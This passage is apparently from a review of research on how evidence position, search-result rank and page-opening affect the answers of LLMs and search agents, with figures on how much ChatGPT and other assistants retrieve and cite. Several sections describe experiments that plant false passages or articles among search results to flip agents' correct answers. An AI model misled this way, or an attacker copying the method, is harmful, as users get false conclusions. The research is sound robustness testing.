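Input length can have a large effect even when the text surrounding the evidence is unrelated to it. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to judge about 8,900 claims from three collections as true or false. For each claim, they put all the evidence in one block and inserted it at 11 different depths in unrelated text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. The inputs ranged from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens.

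Accuracy was generally higher when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the input. On FEVEROUS, a collection with equal numbers of true and false claims, Llama 3.1 70B scored 62 percent from the claim alone and 82 percent with only the evidence added. With the evidence at the start of an 8,192-token input, it scored at least 83 percent. With the evidence 70 percent of the way through, it scored 64 percent, barely better than with no evidence. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 52 percent with the evidence halfway through the longest input, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing and below the 62 percent it scored without evidence.

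Qwen3-32B was steadier, although it has fewer than half the parameters of the larger Llama. At the longest length it scored 81 to 83 percent at nearly every depth, but at 4,096 tokens its accuracy fell from 80 percent when the evidence came first to 70 percent when it came last.

### When the passage that moves is false

These tests all score accuracy, whereas *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a false passage can change an answer that a model would otherwise get right. Its reordering experiment used 500 trivia questions and compressed versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The researchers first recorded which questions each model answered correctly with no documents, 338 for Llama and 259 for Qwen. They then edited a passage to support a particular wrong answer and put it first, second or last among four passages. The other three contained neither the correct answer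 nor the wrong one.

The models gave up a correct answer for the false one in more than half of cases. They did so more often when the false passage came last. The table shows the increase from first to last place in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals:

| Instruction | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the documents as the primary source of truth | 3.8 (−0.3 to 8.0) | 11.6 (7.7 to 15.8) |
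| Prefer your own knowledge if they conflict with well-known facts | 6.2 (1.8 to 10.7) | 8.1 (3.9 to 12.7) |

The whole input was at most 370 tokens, so position can affect the conclusion even in a short context. The wording of the instruction mattered about as much as position. Averaged over the three positions, telling the models to trust the documents raised the rate of false answers by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen. The researchers checked these edited passages only with automatic text matching, so a few may not clearly support the wrong answer.

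### Which experiments resemble web search

The effects are large in experiments that move only one passage or one block of evidence, and small in experiments that move relevant and distracting passages together.

| Experiment | What moved | What surrounded it | Difference due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The only passage with the answer | 9 to 29 near misses | From about 4 to more than 20 points |
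| Hutter and colleagues | A passage with the answer | 4 random passages | 1 to 2 percent in the larger models |
| Hutter and colleagues | A passage with the answer | 4 near misses | 3 to 12 percent in the larger models |
| Bernardelle and colleagues | All the evidence | Up to 16,384 tokens of unrelated text | About 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B at 8,192 tokens |
| Zhou and colleagues | A false passage | 3 unrelated passages | 4 to 12 points |
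| Cuconasu and colleagues | All five retrieved passages | Nothing else | 1 to 3 points |

The test by Cuconasu and colleagues most closely matches a short list of search results, because the model receives whatever the ranking system returned rather than a mixture arranged by an experimenter. The result suggests that, on average, reordering a handful of snippets would switch few factual answers between right and wrong.

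Opened pages are much longer than the passages in that test, which had up to 256 tokens each. Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so an assistant that opens six pages takes in about 15,000, which is about the longest input that Bernardelle and colleagues tested. Position had a large effect on some models at such lengths, though the study's filler text was nothing like a set of search results.

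Web users may also face the situation tested in the experiments with a single relevant passage. For example, one page may report that a court has overturned a ruling while the others describe the ruling as if it still stood. Only that one page has the answer, and the rest are convincing near misses, as in the harder test by Hutter and colleagues. Such questions may be too rare to change an average, but on these questions a badly placed page could keep the user from reaching the right conclusion.

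The effect of position also depends on what the model already knows. Llama 3.3 70B answered 92 percent of the TriviaQA questions correctly with no passages, which leaves little for position to affect. The three smaller models in that study were more sensitive to position on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things that they mostly could not answer from memory. Assistants tend to search when a question depends on recent information, so PopQA is probably the better guide to how position affects their answers.

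Fewer studies have examined questions without a single right answer. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) estimated how strongly the document at each position affected the political and gender bias of an answer. The pattern of influence across positions differed between models, and each position had less influence as the number of documents grew.

### Newer models

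Large recent models show much smaller effects in the original kind of test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, followed Liu and colleagues' method with 20 documents per question, one of which contained the answer. They put it at five different positions and used 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst positions, with the models' extended reasoning switched off:

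| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-5.2's gap in English is about 2 points, roughly a tenth of GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 2023. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison is not exact, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Model size explains part of the drop, because the smallest Qwen3 model still has a gap of almost 7 points. Training probably explains some of the rest, since Qwen3-32B was steadier than the larger and older Llama in the fact-checking test. Li and colleagues also describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune to position bias. Some of GPT-5.2's remaining gap may be chance, since 2 points is only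 about ten questions and the gap between a best and a worst score can never be negative.

The improvement doesn't extend to every task. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, its accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on where the correct option appeared, compared with 3.6 points in English. Choosing from a list of options is more like recommending one of ten products than finding a fact in a document.

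False evidence can also have more influence in some positions than in others. In the main part of RAG-Stress, Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems, including GPT-5.6, by moving a false statement within one passage while keeping the passages in the same order. On one set of questions, with an instruction to trust the documents, GPT-5.6 gave up a correct answer 10 percent of the time when the statement was in the middle of the passage and 23 percent when it was at the end. On another set, the rates were almost equal, at 21 and 20 percent. These figures have no margins of error and cover only position within a passage. They suggest that the position of a false claim may still influence a strong model that reliably finds a fact anywhere in 20 documents.

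## Experiments with agents that choose what to open

To measure how rank affects a model that chooses which pages to open, researchers build small artificial webs in which they know the right answer to every question and control the order of the search results. They then have an agent, a model with search tools, look for the answers.

### Swapping two results on the first page

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested result order on 200 small collections of documents. A program generated the documents by filling templates with invented names and dates, so models could not answer from memory. Each collection had 19 to 29 documents, and a document was typically 17 or 18 words long. The agent could run a keyword search, which returned up to three results, or open one document in full. It had three calls, so it could search once and open two documents,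 or search twice and open one.

For one question, the agent must find out who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents in the collection correctly name Ines Ashdown, and two name Maren Morrow. The first search returns one document naming Ashdown, one naming Morrow, and one about an unrelated person, Maren Marek. Snippets break off after nine words, so they show only the director's first name, "Maren" or "Ines". Both versions of the test return the same three documents, with Morrow's first in one and Ashdown's first in the other.

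When Morrow's document was first in the search results, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched, then opened Morrow's document and then Ashdown's, which left it no more calls. It answered that the sources conflicted and named both people. The graders marked this as making no choice, which counts as not adopting the wrong answer.

Haiku's answer was reasonable, because it had read one document on each side and hadn't seen the documents that gave Ashdown its advantage. The experiment therefore specifically measures how an agent breaks a near tie between two contradictory results.

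The table shows how many percentage points more often each model gave the wrong answer when the document supporting that answer came first. The third column gives the same figure for a version without search, in which the model received all five relevant documents in full. Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna is faster and Sol is more capable.

| Model | Agent searches | All evidence supplied | Declined to choose when searching |
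|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% |

Xiao and Yu detected an effect of result order in nine of the ten models, ranging from 7.6 to 66 points. The exception is Fable 5, which returned empty answers in almost a fifth of trials. Its true effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5 points, depending on what those answers would have been. MiniMax showed the largest effect. The published rates imply that it gave the wrong answer about 69 percent of the time when the wrong document came first and about 3 percent when it came second.

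Some of the effects look smaller because models can decline to choose an answer. When the wrong document came first, GLM-5 committed to an answer in only about 17 of some 200 trials, but in about 16 of those it followed the top result and chose the wrong person. It would usually tell users that the sources conflict.

The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. In the first version, an agent could exceed the limit of three calls by making several at once, and the effect for Opus 5 was 7 points. It was 36 points in the second version, which enforced the limit on every call, and 26 in the final one. In the first two versions, moving a document to the top could also change which documents appeared on the page. The effect was positive for every model in every version, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

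When given all the evidence, nine of the ten models showed no detectable effect of order, which agrees with the small effects in most experiments on short, fixed inputs. This doesn't prove that searching itself causes the sensitivity to order, because other things changed too. The models saw the three-to-two majority instead of a tie, read full text instead of snippets, and didn't have to ration calls. Any of these changes could have removed the effect. Even with all the evidence, GLM-5 still declined to choose in about two thirds of trials.

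### Errors before and after opening

An agent can miss the right answer because it never opens the document that supports it, or it can open that document and still choose the wrong answer. In the formula for weight, order acts through O, the chance of opening, in the first case and through U, the chance of use, in the second. The table separates the two for five models, using trials in which the wrong document came first:

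| Model | Trials in which it opened a document supporting the right answer | Wrong answers in those trials | Wrong answers in the other trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 of 200 | 0% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 190 of 200 | 16% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next | 159 of 200 | 22% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 193 of 200 | 69% | 29% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 181 of 200 | 66% | 100% |

Opus 5 opened a document that supported the right answer in fewer than a third of trials, and all 61 of its wrong answers came from the other trials. A later check found that 8 of the 61 only mentioned the wrong person's name without choosing them, which does not change the pattern. MiniMax opened such a document in nine trials out of ten but still gave the wrong answer two thirds of the time, so getting it to open more pages would have achieved little.

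Xiao and Yu group Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 5 because Sonnet 4.6's error rate was much higher when it had not opened the right document. But Sonnet 4.6 rarely failed to open that document, and about 30 of its 40 wrong answers came after it had opened it. Across the nine models other than Fable 5, about seven in ten wrong answers came after the agent had opened a document supporting the right answer. Opus 5 was the only model in this experiment for which opening clearly accounted for most of the advantage of a high rank, as it did in the invented example used earlier to illustrate the formula.

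However, the design leaves little room for rank to affect which documents the agents open. An agent that can open two of three results can easily read both sides, but with ten results it would have to leave most unopened. The documents are also so short that the snippet shows about half of the text. Opening the document that supports Ashdown adds little more than her surname, whereas opening a real web page can add thousands of words and perhaps a reason to believe it. Because the agents chose what to open, the comparison also can't prove that Opus 5 would have been right every time if it had opened the right document.

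Agents that see similar results can differ greatly in what they open. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added true documents that answered a slightly different question from the one the agent was given. For a question about the official winner of the Best Picture Oscar, such a document might name the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. On 100 questions from xbench, a set of search tasks, snippets from the added documents appeared in every run for both Tongyi DeepResearch and Gemini 3 Flash. Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs, and Gemini did so in 2.

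Tongyi's accuracy also fell more, by 17.3 points compared with 3.3 for Gemini. Tongyi gave the answer to the neighbouring question 27 percent of the time, and Gemini did so 7.7 percent of the time. The models differ in other ways, so opening pages may not explain the whole gap. Still, Gemini appears to have avoided errors by not opening a tempting page, whereas Opus 5 did worse because it left the right page unopened.

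### When opening the other side doesn't help

Telling an agent to read the other side should help if it goes wrong because it has read only one. Xiao and Yu tested this in an experiment on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The agents had eight calls, and each collection had three documents supporting the right answer and three supporting a wrong one. Those supporting the right answer were first-hand records from the time and the others were later attributions, so a careful reader had grounds for choosing between them.

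One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In half of the comparison, the user also mentioned a mistaken belief that the author was Maren Corvane and asked the agent to check it. Wrong suggestions like this lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six of nine models. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Xiao and Yu left out Fable 5 because it gave empty answers.

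The user's suggestion hurt each model at a different stage. GPT-5.6 Luna put the suggested name into 79 percent of its queries, up from 14 percent without a suggestion. The search tool matched keywords, so those queries brought back documents about the suggested person. Luna's results included a document for the right answer in only about 21 percent of trials, down from 76. Qwen3-Next still found such documents in 66 percent of trials but opened one in only about 26 percent, down from 58. MiniMax opened such a document in about two thirds of trials but still followed the user's suggestion in 45 percent of those.

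Xiao and Yu then added one of two instructions. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading answer, and the other told it to open at least one source for each answer it had seen. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model opened a document for the right answer and in how often it answered correctly:

| Model | Search for contrary evidence: opened | Search for contrary evidence: correct | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: correct |
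|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

The two GPT models had been failing to open the evidence, and their accuracy rose almost in step with how often they opened it. GLM-5 had already been opening the evidence. It improved by 30 points with almost no change in what it opened, so the instruction probably changed how it judged what it read. MiniMax opened more of the contrary evidence and did worse under both instructions, and the experiment does not show why. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory and tried only one wording of each instruction. Still, the results show that the number of pages an agent opens does not reliably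 measure whether it has considered both sides.

Early results can also make an agent's later searches less effective. In a third experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten earlier steps down a dead-end line of enquiry, then checked whether they found a more useful one. Qwen3-Next did so in every trial without the record, in 87 percent after ten neutral steps of similar length, and in 23.5 percent after the dead end. Seven other models found the useful line 3.6 to 17.4 points less often after the dead end than after the neutral steps, and MiniMax was unaffected. Most of these agents could recover from a bad start within a budget of 12 calls.

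### One false article at the top

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used a much larger artificial web and allowed far more searching. They generated 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites and asked 587 questions about them, ten times each. Each search returned ten results with titles, snippets and site names, and the agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds. In the altered version, the top result of the agent's first search was a false article written for that question.

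One question was about the maximum penalty per violation of an invented law on AI agents in financial markets. At least four articles gave the right figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study and attributed the lower figure to an abandoned draft. GPT-4o went wrong in choosing what to open. It searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90 percent confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 went wrong after opening five or six articles, including accurate ones, and gave the same answer.

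GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 percent to 18.2 percent when the false article was present. The older models o3, o1 and GPT-4o lost 23 to 32 points, and two small models answered almost nothing correctly whether or not it was present. The agents barely reacted to the conflict. GPT-5 made an average of 6.61 tool calls with the false article and 6.45 without it, although it was allowed to make many more.

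People did far better than the agents with the same search tool, scoring 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it. Both groups had been warned that some sources might be unreliable. The check covered only 50 questions from one of the four artificial webs, and its description is not quite complete, since a score of exactly 93 percent is impossible on 50 answers. Each question also appeared both with and without the false article, so a person could have remembered an earlier answer. Shah and Ozgur use the result only to show that the questions were solvable, and it is good enough evidence for that.

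### Did the rank do the damage?

The fall of 47 points could come entirely from the false article's presence, because the experiment added the article and ranked it at the top at the same time. No version put the same article at rank 5 or rank 10. The article was also persuasive, since it answered the question directly and explained away the correct figure. Shah and Ozgur hypothesize that agents rely on top results, but they don't claim that a false article lower down would do the same harm.

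Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, ran the missing comparison on a different task. They gave 100 research assignments to two open-source systems that search repeatedly and write a report, each paired with three different models. Up to three false documents appeared among the results of a search. The researchers moved these documents to the front of the list, moved them to the back, or left them where their relevance put them. The table shows how often the final report adopted the false conclusion:

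| Place of the false documents | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Front of the list | 66.2% |
| Spread by relevance | 65.5% |
| Back of the list | 64.5% |

None of the reports reached the false conclusion when the researchers added no false documents. Adding just one raised the rate to 54.7 percent. The rank of the false documents hardly affected the results in this experiment.

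Rank may still matter in other conditions. Even a document at the back of the list was among the results the agent received, so the comparison does not cover the top-k cut-off. The researchers also wrote each snippet to state or imply the false conclusion, which gave agents less need to open the document. Some of the conclusions were about things that don't exist. One was that the chemistry program Gaussian 23 has a special command for handling molecules whose orientation is uncertain. Few real pages would have reason to deny this, so there may have been no competing result that could benefit from a better rank. Order may have mattered so much more in the Stellenbrook test because the competing answer was right beside the false one.

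*DRNOISE* (2026) also found severe harm, and it left the false document's rank to the search system. It uses 100 tasks in which the right answer follows from combining several records but no single record states it. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. The certificate and delivery records point to Brindle Components. The researchers added one trade review that falsely named Orison Fabrication.

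Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 points in the four models that had done well without the false document. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 81.7 to 15.7 percent. Agents often retrieved accurate records and still gave the false answer. The review probably ranked high because it matched the wording of the question better than a delivery record would. So *DRNOISE* can't measure the effect of rank either, but it shows that one false page can greatly reduce accuracy even when nobody manipulates the ranking.

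Another weakness of the experiment by Shah and Ozgur is the age of its models. GPT-5 was the newest of the six, and OpenAI has since replaced it several times, so its score of 18.2 percent is a poor guide to current assistants. But *DRNOISE* shows that newer models still have the problem. GPT-5.4 and the other more recent models it tested lost at least as much accuracy, on tasks that gave the false answer a greater advantage.

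When a false document arrived mattered more than where it ranked in a list. In another test by Zhu and colleagues, 40.5 percent of reports adopted the false conclusion when the documents appeared in the first search, compared with 85.5 percent when they appeared at the end of the last list before the system wrote its report. An agent that reads a false claim early has time to find better information, and a late document is also nearer the end of the model's input. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with their misleading but true documents, which they always put at the top of a results page. Tongyi adopted the wrong answer in 9 of 100 cases when the document came early in the search and in 15 when it came late, but this difference is small enough to be chance.

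### Picking from a list of 48 titles

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 13 language models they tested had little preference for the top of a list. The task in their paper, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, was quite different from web search but resembles choosing which results to open. Each agent saw the titles of 48 unfamiliar songs and was asked to pick exactly four whose lyrics it wanted to read. For each model, 1,440 separate agents saw the titles in random order, so no position had better songs on average. An even spread would give each position about 120 picks per model.

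Most models came close to that. Only two small or older models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, modestly preferred items at the top. People showed a much stronger preference for top items in Music Lab, a 2006 experiment that offered participants 48 songs by unknown bands. On this evidence, the human rank discounts used to score search engines would overstate how much a model favors top results when choosing what to read.

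The comparison with people is loose. Music Lab participants listened to recordings and could stop whenever they liked, which they did after fewer than four songs on average. Someone who tries the first few songs and leaves will produce a strong position effect even without believing that the top songs are better. The models had to pick four and could see the whole list without extra effort. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark.

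The task also differs from web search in ways that could hide a preference for high ranks. A search engine puts the results it judges most relevant first, so an agent has a sensible reason to start at the top. The order of the songs carried no information, and nothing in the prompt suggested that it did. A search agent can also stop after one page that seems to answer the question, whereas the song task required four choices before the model read any lyrics. Those choices were a matter of taste, with no right answer.

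Another part of the study suggests that order may matter more when models know what it represents. When models could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song, their recommendations shifted from those they made without the counts. Sorting the list by those counts, and telling the models so, increased the shift in 12 of the 13 models. Part of this increase could come from models attending to the top of a list they knew was sorted, but the design can't separate that from a stronger response to the counts.

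The song study tested for position bias only in which titles a model chose to read. In the Stellenbrook-type tests, most of the wrong answers came after the agent had opened a document supporting the right answer. Apart from Opus 5 and Fable 5, the models in those tests opened the lower-ranked document that supported the right answer, or another that did, in about 80 percent of trials or more. An agent can therefore choose fairly evenly which results to read and still decide which of two conflicting pages to believe based on their order in the results.

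## How much deployed assistants retrieve and open

The documented settings limit how much an assistant can read, but they don't show how much it reads for an ordinary question, so outsiders have had to record that.

The most detailed public record is *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) by RESONEO, a digital-marketing consultancy. In July 2026, RESONEO captured 1,249 ChatGPT answers with a browser extension that records the data ChatGPT streams to the browser, including fields not shown on screen. The company gave the same prompts to free and paid accounts. 682 answers came from instant mode and 567 from thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it replies.

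RESONEO has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on being found in search. A co-founder, Olivier de Segonzac, wrote a second version, *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack*, for the trade publication Search Engine Land and discloses the connection there. RESONEO also chose the prompts, but it describes its method in detail and offers the extension for free, so others can repeat the counts.

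| Median per answer | Free account, instant mode | Paid account, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 1 | 6 |
| Results | 11 | 100 |
| Different websites | 8 | 28 |

Figures on how often ChatGPT opens pages do not quite agree. Search Engine Land reports that ChatGPT opened no page in 93 percent of instant answers. The July study suggests an even higher share, since only two of the 176 answers with opened pages came from outside paid thinking mode. For thinking mode, a summary table puts the share that opened pages at one conversation in six, but the detailed count is 174 answers, or 31 percent. On either figure, most thinking answers also relied on titles and snippets alone. When ChatGPT did open pages, it opened about four on average.

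The totals for retrieved addresses also differ, with 58,000 in the July study's headline and 61,332 in its text and the trade version. The smaller number probably covers only the results that RESONEO used to calculate citation rates, which add up to 58,293. ChatGPT opened about one address in 80 on either count. That pooled rate describes few users, because almost half the answers came from thinking mode, which free accounts did not offer in July, and more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users have free accounts.

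Data captured by academic researchers show a smaller gap between the modes. Jiang and colleagues recorded an average of 18.7 main results per answer for GPT-5.3 Instant, 23.5 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 73.5 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These numbers need not match RESONEO's medians, because Jiang and colleagues used different questions and reported averages, which a few very long searches can raise.

### How ChatGPT's snippets are cut

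In July, almost all instant-mode results, except those for questions about live events, came from an index labeled "labrador" in the data stream. RESONEO concludes that the index is OpenAI's own. For each page, ChatGPT received the address, the full title and a snippet of about 200 characters.

RESONEO downloaded 534 pages that ChatGPT had cited and compared each with its snippet. The snippet usually starts at or just before the page's main heading and stops at about 202 characters. A typical heading takes up 51 of those, leaving about 146 characters, or roughly 25 words, for the text that follows. A category label, a date or an image description can use up some of that space, and one snippet consisted entirely of a table of contents.

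OpenAI appears to extract the snippet when its crawler visits the page, before anyone has asked a question. Nearly all the pages that came up for several different queries had exactly the same snippet each time. Suppose a page headed "Heat pump grants for homeowners" gives the income limit in its sixth paragraph. Whether a user asks about the income limit or how to apply, ChatGPT receives the heading and the opening sentence. It can't learn the limit from the page without opening it, even if the page is at rank 1. Ordinary search engines reduce this problem by choosing text that matches the query.

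The snippet also stays the same until the index updates it. About 13 percent of snippets were more than a month behind the crawler's latest visit, so a correction at the top of a page may take weeks to reach an instant answer.

News articles carry more text than other results because the index supplies a machine-written summary of around 1,100 characters. RESONEO found that ChatGPT cited about one news article in eight, a higher rate than for results in general. That higher rate may partly explain why Jiang and colleagues found longer snippets among cited results. RESONEO also found that in thinking mode, three quarters of the results came from Google, with snippets of about 160 characters.

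### What changed in August

The July contrast between 11 results and 100 was soon out of date. On 6 August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a Think button for free users and a slider with which Plus and Pro subscribers choose how much thought goes into an answer. RESONEO then replayed its prompts:

| Comparison | Results per conversation | Different websites |
|---|---|---|
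| Free account, from Instant to Think | 15.1 to 35.3 | 9.8 to 16.3 |
| Paid thinking at medium effort, from July to August | 47.2 to 33.9 | 21.9 to 15.5 |
| Paid thinking at advanced effort, from July to August | 67 to 40.5 | 29.5 to 14.7 |

A free user who presses Think now gets about as many results as a subscriber at medium effort, but from a different ranking. Free Think took 75 percent of its results from OpenAI's own index and 3 percent from Google's ordinary web results, while paid thinking took 75 percent from Google. The update does not include the number of pages opened, so Think may retrieve twice as many snippets without reading any more pages in full.

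ChatGPT's paid thinking mode began searching less widely between 26 and 31 July, before OpenAI's announcement. At medium effort, queries per conversation fell from 3.56 to 1.90. At high effort, the share of queries restricted to a single website rose from 41 to 58 percent between late July and mid-August, as ChatGPT more often picked a likely useful site before searching.

Searchable, a company that tracks how often brands appear in AI answers, reports a jump in the opposite direction in *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* (2026). Across 266,182 prompts that it ran both before and after 8 August, the number of pages ChatGPT displayed as consulted rose from 11.6 to 22.5 per answer. Searchable says it can't tell whether ChatGPT began to do more research or only to display more of it. Links within the answers also rose, from 0.49 to 0.82 per answer, and a fuller list of sources can't explain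 that. But RESONEO, which reads the underlying data, detected no change in the number of results in free instant mode. The two companies may have captured different modes, and the modes had also become less distinct, with reasoning appearing in 97 percent of RESONEO's free instant answers in August, up from less than 1 percent in July.

ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-6 models, so these counts are not a reliable guide to how much it reads now, but they show that the amount can change by a third or more within a few weeks.

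### Pages retrieved and pages cited

For other assistants, most studies compare the pages a search returned with the pages the answer cited. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers from spring 2025, collected by LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same question. It calls a page "visited" if the search log lists it, whether or not the model opened it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used conversations with four assistants, which 613 people had donated. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) put 651 questions about home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, a small model that developers can use with OpenAI's search tool.

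| Assistant | Pages retrieved or logged | Pages cited | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | Strauss and colleagues, medians |
| Gemini | 4 | 0 | Strauss and colleagues, medians |
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 | Strauss and colleagues, medians |
| ChatGPT | 43 | 4.0 | Amani and colleagues, averages |
| Claude | 17 | 3.5 | Amani and colleagues, averages |
| Grok | 41 | 0.7 | Amani and colleagues, averages |
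| DeepSeek | 14 | 4.9 | Amani and colleagues, averages |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26 | 3 | Chen and Koudas, averages |

The pages in GPT-4o's logs matched its citations perfectly, but the logs were probably incomplete. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI listed few pages beyond those the model cited. Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92 percent of answers, although it had usually searched.

The large totals for ChatGPT and Grok come from several short lists of results. ChatGPT's search returned 14 results for each of about three queries, and Grok's returned 9 for each of four or five. DeepSeek's returned only 5 or 6 per query. None of these assistants normally received the 40th result for any query.

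Amani and colleagues split answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok into individual claims and found that 14 to 53 percent of them were supported only by search results the answer did not cite. However, they checked the claims against full pages, so if a model saw only a snippet, the fact may have come from its training rather than the page.

Citation counts also depend on where researchers collect the answers. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared consumer products with the corresponding developer models on mental-health questions. ChatGPT cited 22.0 sources per answer in the product and 3.8 through the developer interface, partly because the developer model searched the web for only half of the requests. For Google and Perplexity, the two counts differed by no more than about three sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) counted 14.7 cited sources per answer for ChatGPT, 8.4 for Copilot, 7.9 for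 Perplexity and 7.3 for Gemini, on questions about politics, health and the environment. The figures for GPT-5.4 nano may therefore be a poor guide to ChatGPT's own app.

Counts of opened pages are much rarer. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, 2026) asked agents for long research reports, which should encourage reading. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 9 to 19 percent of the pages it cited, depending on the set of questions, and the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol opened 16 to 30 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 fetched 1.1 to 3.5 percent of its cited pages, and Claude Opus 5.5 fetched 0.2 to 2.3 percent. But Anthropic encrypts the text that its search tool returns, so the researchers could count only separate page fetches. Claude may have read much of those pages in the search results without fetching them, so the GPT and Claude figures can't be compared fairly.

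Website owners can't fill this gap from their server logs, because an assistant can read a page without contacting the site. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, planted unique codes in test pages and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reuse a page fetched for one user to answer another. This independently supports RESONEO's earlier finding, from its own tagged pages, that ChatGPT does so. Chen and colleagues also found that xAI's Grok reads only the first 0.5 megabytes of a page, and that none of the services they tested read text that appears only after JavaScript runs.

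### Does opening a page lead to a citation?

RESONEO's most quoted finding is that ChatGPT cited 74 percent of the pages it opened (326 of 440) and 7 percent of those it retrieved but did not open (4,303 of 57,853). The study's heading for this result, "What gets opened gets cited", suggests that opening a page makes a citation much more likely.

Part of the gap in citation rates between opened and unopened pages arises because the comparison pools both modes, and the long result lists in thinking mode supply most of the unopened pages. An answer with 100 results and eight citations can cite at most 8 percent of its results. A fairer test would compare opened and unopened pages within the same answer, at similar ranks and with similar snippets.

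The model may also open pages it has already selected to cite. RESONEO says ChatGPT mostly opened official and primary sources, such as regulations and company documentation, which it would be likely to cite anyway. Suppose ChatGPT chose its sources from the snippets, then opened pages to check details. If three quarters of the opened pages were among those sources, the citation rate for opened pages would be about 74 percent even if opening them had no effect.

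Chen and Koudas found some evidence that a model favours certain websites before reading anything. They asked GPT-5.4 nano, without search, which websites it would recommend for each question. When it then searched, 47 percent of its citations went to websites it had named, compared with 25 percent when they matched the citations against its recommendations for a different question. The comparison covers whole websites rather than individual pages, and a site the model knows may simply be a good source. Still, the result makes it plausible that ChatGPT often favours a page before opening it.

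ChatGPT can also cite a page without opening it. RESONEO's counts imply that ChatGPT had not opened 93 percent of the results it cited. In instant mode, it cited 14.9 percent of results without a snippet, compared with 8.2 percent of those with one. RESONEO can't explain this difference, though many of the results without a snippet appeared in answers about local businesses, where a map may have supplied the information.

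Opening a page probably has its own effect on whether ChatGPT cites it. ChatGPT did not cite 114 of the 440 opened pages, and it may have rejected some of them after reading. A system prompt that RESONEO published in March also told ChatGPT to cite any page it took information from, so what it found on a page could lead it to cite that page. To measure the effect, researchers could take pairs of results with similar ranks and snippets, open one of each pair at random for the model and compare the citation rates. They could also edit some of the opened pages to contradict their snippets, to see whether reading changes the answer's conclusion as well as its links.

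### Why assistants read so little

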